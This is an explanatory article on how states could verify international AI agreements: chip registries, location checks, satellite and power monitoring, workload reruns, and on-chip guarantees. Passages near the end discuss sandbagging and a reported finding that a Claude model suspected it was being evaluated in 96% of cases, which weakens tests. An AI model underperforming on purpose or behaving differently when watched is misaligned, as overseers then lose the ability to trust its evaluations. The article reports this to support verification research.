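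The comparison fails in more important ways. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure doesn't fall every year, as the number of chips needed for a given model does when chips and algorithms improve. The total stock is also growing by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, as Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

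Companies buy chips in the millions to answer customers' questions, recommend videos and design drugs, so owning 30,000 is not suspicious in itself, whereas weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian uses. Nuclear material also leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab, while a stolen chip looks much like any other computer part. Accounting for chips also requires knowing how many there were at the start, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central system that has tracked the chips already sold.

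### How many chips the 10^26 rule would have to find

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, and a run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The earlier calculation for a 10^26 run needed only 25,000 chips because it assumed that each sustained 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, rather than the 4 × 10^14 assumed here.

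Each H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The whole run would draw about 45 megawatts before cooling, which is as much as 37,000 average American homes use.

Newer chips change the answer a lot. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Nvidia's B200 and B300 are each worth about 2.5 H100s and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 0.76. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, about 2 kilowatts for each newer Nvidia chip and 1.5 for each Huawei one:

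| Chip | Number needed for 90 days | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 42,000 | 64 MW |

A limit written as a number of chips would soon be out of date, so inspectors would also need to know the type of each chip. A developer could use fewer chips by taking longer, and one willing to wait a year would need only about 3,200 of the newer Nvidia chips.

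### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites can show a building's size, cooling equipment and power supply, and whether construction has finished. Infrared sensors can also detect heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider hard to mask because chips give off so much of it.

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates how much outsiders can learn about a data centre. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the site's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone had very few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably did not house powerful AI chips. The other two had four finished buildings with dense cooling. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that these four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

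They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosting around the fans indicated that the blades were turning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, three buildings seemed to be in use, with about 170 megawatts of equipment.

Because the satellite images did not show the chips, Cottier and Bye estimated their number from figures for Huawei's sales, assuming that chips are installed four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

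Although the range is wide, it is enough to show that Horinger could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation. The run would take 36 days with 81,000 H100-equivalents, 80 days at the bottom of the range and 21 days at the top. The images cannot show whether Horinger has carried out such a run.

The estimate also depends heavily on the chips being Huawei's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that Huawei's system used 2.5 times as much power per FLOP as a comparable Nvidia one. If the buildings contained Nvidia chips of that generation, the same 170 megawatts could support around 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the range. There is no sign that they do, but an inspector checking a state suspected of cheating could not assume the chips were Huawei's.

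Huawei was not hiding the site either. It had published documents about the servers there, from which the researchers learned where to look and what to expect. A better test would be a site that its owner wanted to hide, but a site that was successfully hidden would not appear in any public study.

Surveys of a whole country are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They surveyed more than 1,000 facilities and estimate the capacity at above 24 gigawatts. The 45-megawatt run would use about 0.2% of that.

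### Electricity records

Energy monitoring measures a site's electricity use through grid records, meters or espionage. If observers know which chips the site has, they can use this measurement to estimate a rough upper limit on its computation. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures when those figures did not match the country's energy use.

The 90-day run on H100s would use about 97 gigawatt-hours. The same electricity would support roughly 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP on the newer Nvidia chips, so anyone who misidentified the hardware could miss a violation or infer one that never happened. Other industries also use this much electricity, and grid records do not include power that a site generates for itself. Wasil and colleagues think coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

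### Customs, sales and financial records

Customs records show what crosses a border, who sent it and who received it. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement notices and Southeast Asian trade data to trace some restricted Nvidia chips into China. It found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 of the chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

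The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain around 440 chips, and the chips for the 10^26 run would be worth almost $1 billion. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in documents.

Purchases of $1 billion should be easier to notice. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual ones, as they already do for suspected money laundering. But a bank sees the company that pays, which may not be the one that ends up with the chips. C4ADS examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found a complicated ownership structure with possible ties to China.

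Records are also weaker once the chips arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that buyers in China can redirect chips after import, and that the line between commercial and military use there is blurred. Chips a country makes for itself do not pass through customs.

### Whistleblowers

An insider can reveal what a building is for and whether managers have lied about it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 it fined Merrill Lynch $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million.

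Employees would find it harder to report a government's secret AI project than to report a bank, because the government could isolate staff, threaten their families or keep the team very small. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would make it easier for employees to speak up but would need the government's permission. A tip may also be mistaken or malicious, so investigators would want other evidence before accusing anyone.

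### Chip registries

A registry lists each chip's identity, owner and location, and owners update it whenever they sell or move a chip. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Inspectors could start at the factories by estimating their maximum output from the floor space and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. They could then compare that estimate with the number of chips that entered the registry.

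Existing chips are the main difficulty. Governments would have to rely on owners to declare them, with some help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Rapid growth would make the problem relatively smaller. If world computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, today's chips will provide at most an eighth of it after 21 months.

The stock of older chips would still be very large in absolute terms. Companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026. That is enough for more than 600 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. A registry of new chips could therefore cover 95% of the world's capacity and still omit all the chips a violator would need.

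### Location checks

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. In the method with the most support, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 300 kilometres away:

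300,000 km per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 km

A chip that answers quickly enough might well be in Malaysia, but it cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion could also cause the delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the method does not reveal a chip's exact position or the data it processes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cost of tracking chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It recommends automatic signals backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. It also proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should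 be, since a chip may change hands several times.

Security is a bigger concern for a treaty than cost. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Most smugglers may be unable to do this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand the most capable governments. They expect secure replacements to take at least two years, including time for both sides to confirm that the design contains no hidden access. Convincing both sides may be difficult. Schneier (2025) records in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown function.

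Even a perfect location check would not show who controls or uses a chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues.

### The American Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of this by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. In December negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 8 December, Congress had not held its final votes but expected to pass the bill within days.

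The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips covered by American export rules. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company statements and location signals as options. These would produce very different evidence, since a company that smuggles chips can also sign a false statement.

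The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill would not turn chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

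The act would help build part of a verification system, but other governments would have little reason to rely on it. It would cover exported chips, but not chips inside the United States or China's own chips, and the information would go to American officials.

### Counting chips on site

Visiting a data centre is the least technical method and probably the most convincing. Inspectors compare chips with the registry, look for tampering and can leave cameras to show whether anyone removes equipment. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says governments could start inspections almost immediately, whereas secure chips need further development.

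Arms control offers several models for inspection. New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to count specific weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice inspection of another member it suspects of a violation. Both depend on the host letting inspectors in.

Inspectors do not need to check every chip. Suppose that a share p of the registry's entries is false, because the chip is missing or its owner is misusing it, and inspectors check n entries at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong. The chance of finding at least one violation is

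1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the entries in a chip registry are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The same number of checks works almost as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000.

But 1% of a world registry of 20 million H100s would be 200,000 chips, six times as many as the 10^26 run needs. The 32,000 chips for that run are only 0.16% of the total. Three hundred checks would have a 38% chance of finding at least one of them, and inspectors would need about 1,900 checks, still a manageable number, for a 95% chance.

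The formula makes several assumptions that a real inspection might not meet:

- Every check is perfect. This is plausible when inspectors only need to see whether a chip is present, but much less so when they are looking for misuse. If they recognise only half of the violations they examine, the chance for 300 checks at 1% falls from 95% to 78%.
- The choice is random and the owner cannot prepare for it. The Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that regular visits would give owners time to move things.
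- Each check is independent. Suppose that all the false entries are at one of 100 data centres and inspectors visit five. They have a 5% chance of choosing the right one, however many thousands of chips they count.
- The registry is complete. Chips that nobody registered have no entry to check, so no number of checks will find them.

Inspectors would also find innocent errors. If clerks had recorded 1% of locations wrongly, a sample of 300 would contain three errors on average, even in a country that was fully complying. An agreement would need a procedure for resolving such errors before anyone treated them as violations.

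### Smuggled and uncounted chips

Recent smuggling cases suggest that a registry could start with large gaps. CSET says that AI chips are indisputably reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but that the exact volume is unknown. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says American export officials cannot reliably tell where chips go after the first sale.

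American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through an intermediary that was sending them to China, according to Epoch AI. At $30,000 each, that would be around 80,000 chips, or fewer if the sum includes the servers around them. Either way, this case alone would probably involve more chips than the 10^26 run needs. Reporting by Bloomberg suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. The accounting equation is meant to reveal such gaps, although journalists found this one.

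Smugglers sometimes move components rather than finished products. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. The factory's sales records would have shown a different buyer for those chips.

Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips by running simulations based on evidence about how chips leave the legal supply chain and how many dealers sell them in China. This makes good use of indictments and news reports, but those describe smugglers who were caught or noticed, and the others may operate on a different scale.

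ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total computing capacity available to China. One adds up legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud services, and reaches 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other works back from the amount of AI that people in China use and reaches 2.8 million. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate, because the second estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and its author already knew the first. If the true figure were only 2% higher than 2.7 million, the difference would be 54,000 H100-equivalents, again more than enough for the run.

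### Chips rented abroad

A company can also rent chips located abroad from a cloud provider. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese customers use between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through American cloud services. The lower figure is about 20 times what a 10^26 run needs, and the upper one is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has. Cloud providers may know the true number, but they do not publish it.

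The US government has started to restrict remote access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such access from being used to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such power to these companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

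The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, which would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. But the rule depends on the exporter knowing who the customer is and who owns it, which can be hard to establish, as Megaspeed's ownership shows.

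Renting also complicates an international count. If a Chinese company rents 32,000 chips in Malaysia to train a model, inspectors in both countries will find every registered chip in its place. The provider's billing records could show who rented the chips and for how long, but a bill for 90 days could cover either training or answering customers' questions.

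## Checking what the chips compute and what a model can do

Inspectors need workload verification to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use of the same chips. This means checking that the calculations done on the chips match what their owner declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its declared models as it claims, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Counting chips helps mainly with the last task. The others require some knowledge of what the chips calculated, but developers do not want a foreign government to see their code, data or model weights.

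### Committing to a record

Suppose a developer declares a 90-day training run on 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the run uses about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer's government sends no notification. The developer can use hashes to support this claim without revealing the model. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

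During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights every hour, along with the code and the data that the chips processed since the last save. It keeps these files and sends only their hashes to the verifier. The developer cannot then change a file without detection, because the altered file would no longer match its hash. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces the method to proof of learning, a technique that the researcher Yonadav Shavit later adapted for regulators.

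### Rerunning a sample

The verifier then picks some hours at random, and the developer brings the files for those hours to a neutral data centre, which releases only the outcome of the check. Computers there check the files against the hashes, load the weights from the start of each hour, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the next saved copy.

A 90-day run has 2,160 hourly segments. If the developer fabricated 5% of them, the formula used earlier for chip inspections gives 60 random checks a 95% chance of finding at least one. But each segment took 29,000 chips an hour, so repeating 60 of them would occupy 1,000 chips for about 72 days. Saving the weights every six minutes instead of every hour would cut that to roughly a week but require ten times as much storage. For a model with a trillion weights, 21,600 copies at 2 terabytes each would take up 43 petabytes, and restarting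 from a saved point usually requires storing other data as well.

Both sides have to trust the neutral data centre. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves. Nobody has built a neutral data centre for this purpose yet.

Rounding is another difficulty. Chips can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the result, so an honest rerun may not match exactly. The verifier then has to accept small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that these differences give cheats plausible deniability and could carry hidden messages. Its solution is software that reproduces every rounding decision of the original chip on an ordinary processor. An expert interviewed by Baker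 and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real ones, so exact reruns may only be practical for small samples.

Checking a finished model's answers is easier than checking its training. Language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) describes how a verifier using the same random seed as the provider can reproduce nearly all of these choices. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected whether a provider had compressed the weights to four bits each. Anyone can already use a version of it to spot-check companies that serve open-weight models, and the researchers tried this on several providers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Checking a secret model would still require the neutral data centre.

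A developer might also forge a training record that passes a rerun without having done the declared work. Baker and colleagues say that detecting such forgeries requires further tests, which they list among the unsolved research problems.

### Testing whether the record is complete

An accurate record can still leave out a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that its verified work leaves too little chip time for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days, and the 10^26 run needs about 2.9 million. If reruns confirm that declared work used 6.5 million chip-days, at most 2.5 million are unexplained, which is too few for the run. At a site with a million chips, however, the same run would use only about 3% of the available time. The owner could say that those chips were idle or that the declared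 work ran slowly, and the verifier would need physical evidence to check that claim.

Electricity use is fairly weak evidence on its own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out, and reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the hidden amount was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It fell to 0.059 times under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. At the site with 100,000 chips, 5.9% of capacity is about 530,000 chip-days, far too few for the run. At the site with a million chips, it is 5.3 million chip-days, enough for almost two runs.

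Recognising what kind of work a chip is doing is easier than measuring how much it does. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A detector learned the patterns of permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among queries, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It also recognised at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. Earlier detectors that learned from examples of training did worse against some unfamiliar disguises, and their detection rate fell to 43% in one test.

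This result is encouraging, and it begins to fill a gap Ansari pointed out in April, when no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. But the test used only one chip in a laboratory, which is very different from a data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very imprecise. Kimpson did not test an owner who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector. The verifier also has to record the permitted work on the owner's chips first, and if the owner corrupts that recording, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

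Network traffic provides separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. Optical splitters let the owner see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. The device also changes the timing of messages and overwrites unused parts of their headers, where an owner could otherwise hide information. If 0.1% of all records were misreported, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

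The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the data centre, though it would not stop the run itself. Sending 2 terabytes of weights through a hidden channel at one megabit per second would take about six months. Someone could carry them out on a drive much faster, so the design also assumes physical monitoring of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

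### Functions built into the chips

All these methods observe the chip from outside. A hardware-enabled mechanism can instead be built into the chip or attached to it, where it reports on or limits the chip's use. The H100 already has a form of this called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip works and signs a statement about the software it is running. But Nvidia built the feature to protect cloud customers from each other and from their provider, and it does not stop a physical attack by a government that owns the chips. To be useful for large training runs, it also has to cover thousands of chips working together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that existing versions did not yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

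Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious system. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that can monitor everything going in and out. This processor could sign a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without revealing the exact number. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret signing keys and could permanently disable the chip. States could also agree to have the guarantee processor enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit.

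So far this exists only as a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security or on how sophisticated the rules can be. Simpler security hardware has a worrying record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security module that had a high certification, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

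Ansari argues that perfect protection is unnecessary. A government with a good laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could find traces of the tampering. The greater danger is a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the production run would have it.

### Combining the methods

Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. If each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it is

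1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 0.98.

In practice, some of the layers could fail together. A government that used a small, very loyal team might defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spies at once, leaving the three technical layers with an 88% chance of detecting the cheating. Baker and colleagues also say that the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, whereas cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. A state that started verifying today would therefore depend mostly on the human layers, which are the most likely to fail together.

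Automation could weaken those layers further. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large project has many potential whistleblowers. If AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people. Builders and maintenance workers would still know about the data centre, but they might not know what the chips were calculating.

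### The Oxford report

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which agreements states could verify under difficult conditions. They made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

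Their main finding is nevertheless fairly optimistic. States could verify many kinds of agreement without any speculative technology, and could verify rules on computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices have much poorer prospects. Harack and colleagues also find that research and policy decisions made now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify. They rate the types of agreement as follows:

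| Type of agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

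The 10^26 notification rule belongs in the fourth row. The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached on military AI belongs in the last row. One of the problems there is that an army can load different software into a drone after the inspectors leave.

Harack and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to be ready much sooner than new functions inside it. Taps and sensors don't need the most advanced factories, so engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused work. New on-chip functions would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. For rules on data centres, the researchers favour commitments like the hashes described above, which confidential computing or network hardware would make and a neutral data centre would check.

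Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about technology and secrecy, but their favourable ratings depend on governments paying for the work and cooperating on it. They acknowledge this, and expect AI computation to remain largely unverifiable without political will. The report is therefore better evidence that verification is possible than that it is likely.

### How ready the methods are

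Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative, and those a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. It rates physical inspections, cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring as currently deployable, along with software that recognises AI training if the data centre cooperates. On-chip counting of FLOP, proof of training and the guarantee processor still need research and development, and requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative.

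*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another taxonomy of verification methods, also considers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It covers specialised AI chips but does not consider whether a violator could use consumer graphics cards instead. This omission is significant because Harack and colleagues say the best consumer cards are nearly as capable.

A few organisations have started to build working systems. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This is a sensible safeguard because companies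 that sell verification technology have a reason to be optimistic about it.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper, which has both Chinese and Western authors, came out on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It begins with the need to turn governance goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and it calls for further research and testing, because the methods differ in maturity. Inspections and interviews are clear cases of oversight, hashes and reruns of proof, and taps, sensors and secure chips of infrastructure. Grouped in this way, the main methods stood as follows in December 2026:

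| Approach | Method | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Exist in other fields |
| Proof | Rerunning the answers of open-weight models | Demonstrated on commercial services |
| Proof | Rerunning parts of a secret training run | Designed; no neutral data centre exists |
| Infrastructure | Detecting training from electric current | Demonstrated on one chip |
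| Infrastructure | Hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre | Designed |
| Infrastructure | Confidential computing | Exists, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Infrastructure | Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Designed |

### Why capability is harder to verify

Some rules would depend on what a model can do, such as the earlier example of a ban on releasing models that complete more than half of a list of hacking tasks. Workload verification would help in part, because it could confirm that the model in use is the one inspectors tested. But while inspectors with the right files can repeat a past calculation, a limit on capability covers everything the model could do, including things nobody has yet asked it to do.

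A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. If a model fails at a task in 300 independent attempts, inspectors can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an attacker who made a million attempts would still succeed almost 10,000 times. The attacker might also have better tools than the inspectors, write better instructions or give the model extra training.

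The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the tests. A developer could train a model to do badly, or the model could hold back without anyone intending it. Researchers call this sandbagging. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust to deliberate underperformance as "a very difficult open problem". Inspectors could in principle search the training record for signs of sandbagging, but it would be hard to do so without exposing the developer's secrets.

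Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave rather than how able it is, in 96% of cases. A tester who sees good behaviour in such an evaluation therefore cannot safely assume that the model will behave the same way elsewhere. A model that can recognise one kind of test may well recognise another, though the finding does not prove that the model behaved better because of its suspicion or that it would hide an ability.

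Inspectors need considerable skill to get the best performance out of a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares advanced AI with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does little better than untrained people, and outsiders could easily assess it if its owner disclosed how it works. But Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem of a model that changes its behaviour during tests. The study covers only six cases and cannot separate the difficulty caused by more capable AI from that caused by weaker institutions. Still, an agency that understands a model less well than its developer does will probably underestimate what the model can do.

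The tests also need to be partly secret, because developers who know the questions in advance can train their models to pass. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep part of each test private. But a developer will not want to run a foreign government's secret test on its most valuable model, since the test might be a disguised attempt to extract information. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to show that a private test does only what its creators claim, but admit that these may never be perfect.

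Testers have little time to catch up. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, when the answers are easy to check. To find a model's limits, testers need tasks that it cannot do, and those now take experts several days to attempt and sometimes longer to design.

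### How thresholds erode

If capability is so hard to verify, a limit on training compute seems an attractive substitute. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP will require, two years later,

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That run would need about 3,600 H100s for 90 days, or around 1,400 of the newer Nvidia chips. No state would have to notify anyone about it, and the site would be much harder to find because the H100s would draw only about 5 megawatts.

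The rate of three is a rounded assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months implies that the second run could need from about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is also more than two years old, and progress may have sped up since then because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research.

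A treaty could lower its threshold every year, but that would bring in many more universities and ordinary businesses. Small, scattered sites could also carry out more of the training runs it covers. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the best models, but if the threshold keeps falling, it may be enough to train models the treaty covers even if it can't.

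Distillation is a more direct way around a threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its answers to train a smaller one. Ansari describes a company that keeps an above-threshold teacher for internal use and offers customers a smaller model trained with less compute than the threshold. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover the teacher. The 10^26 rule would, because it applies to training runs, but enforcing it would require someone to detect the run.

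Even without distillation, a developer could keep its most capable model for internal research, leaving the public nothing to test. Checks on chip use could help by showing which model is running, which amodo gives as an example of a claim that verification might support. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to rule out the use of AI for prohibited research, and that no check on known chips can exclude progress in a secret data centre.

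Developers also use more and more compute after pre-training, the first stage of training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to Ansari, but can add important abilities. A finished model may also solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer, and a training threshold does not count that computation. These developments also make training harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers, then adjust the weights according to which ones succeeded. From outside, this may look a lot like serving customers. The training that Kimpson recorded was ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

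### Development time and the pace of AI

METR's report also found that the length of the largely software-based tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If devices outside the chip took six months to develop, that length would roughly triple. Over 18 months it would double five times, from 27 hours to more than 860, or about five months of full-time work.

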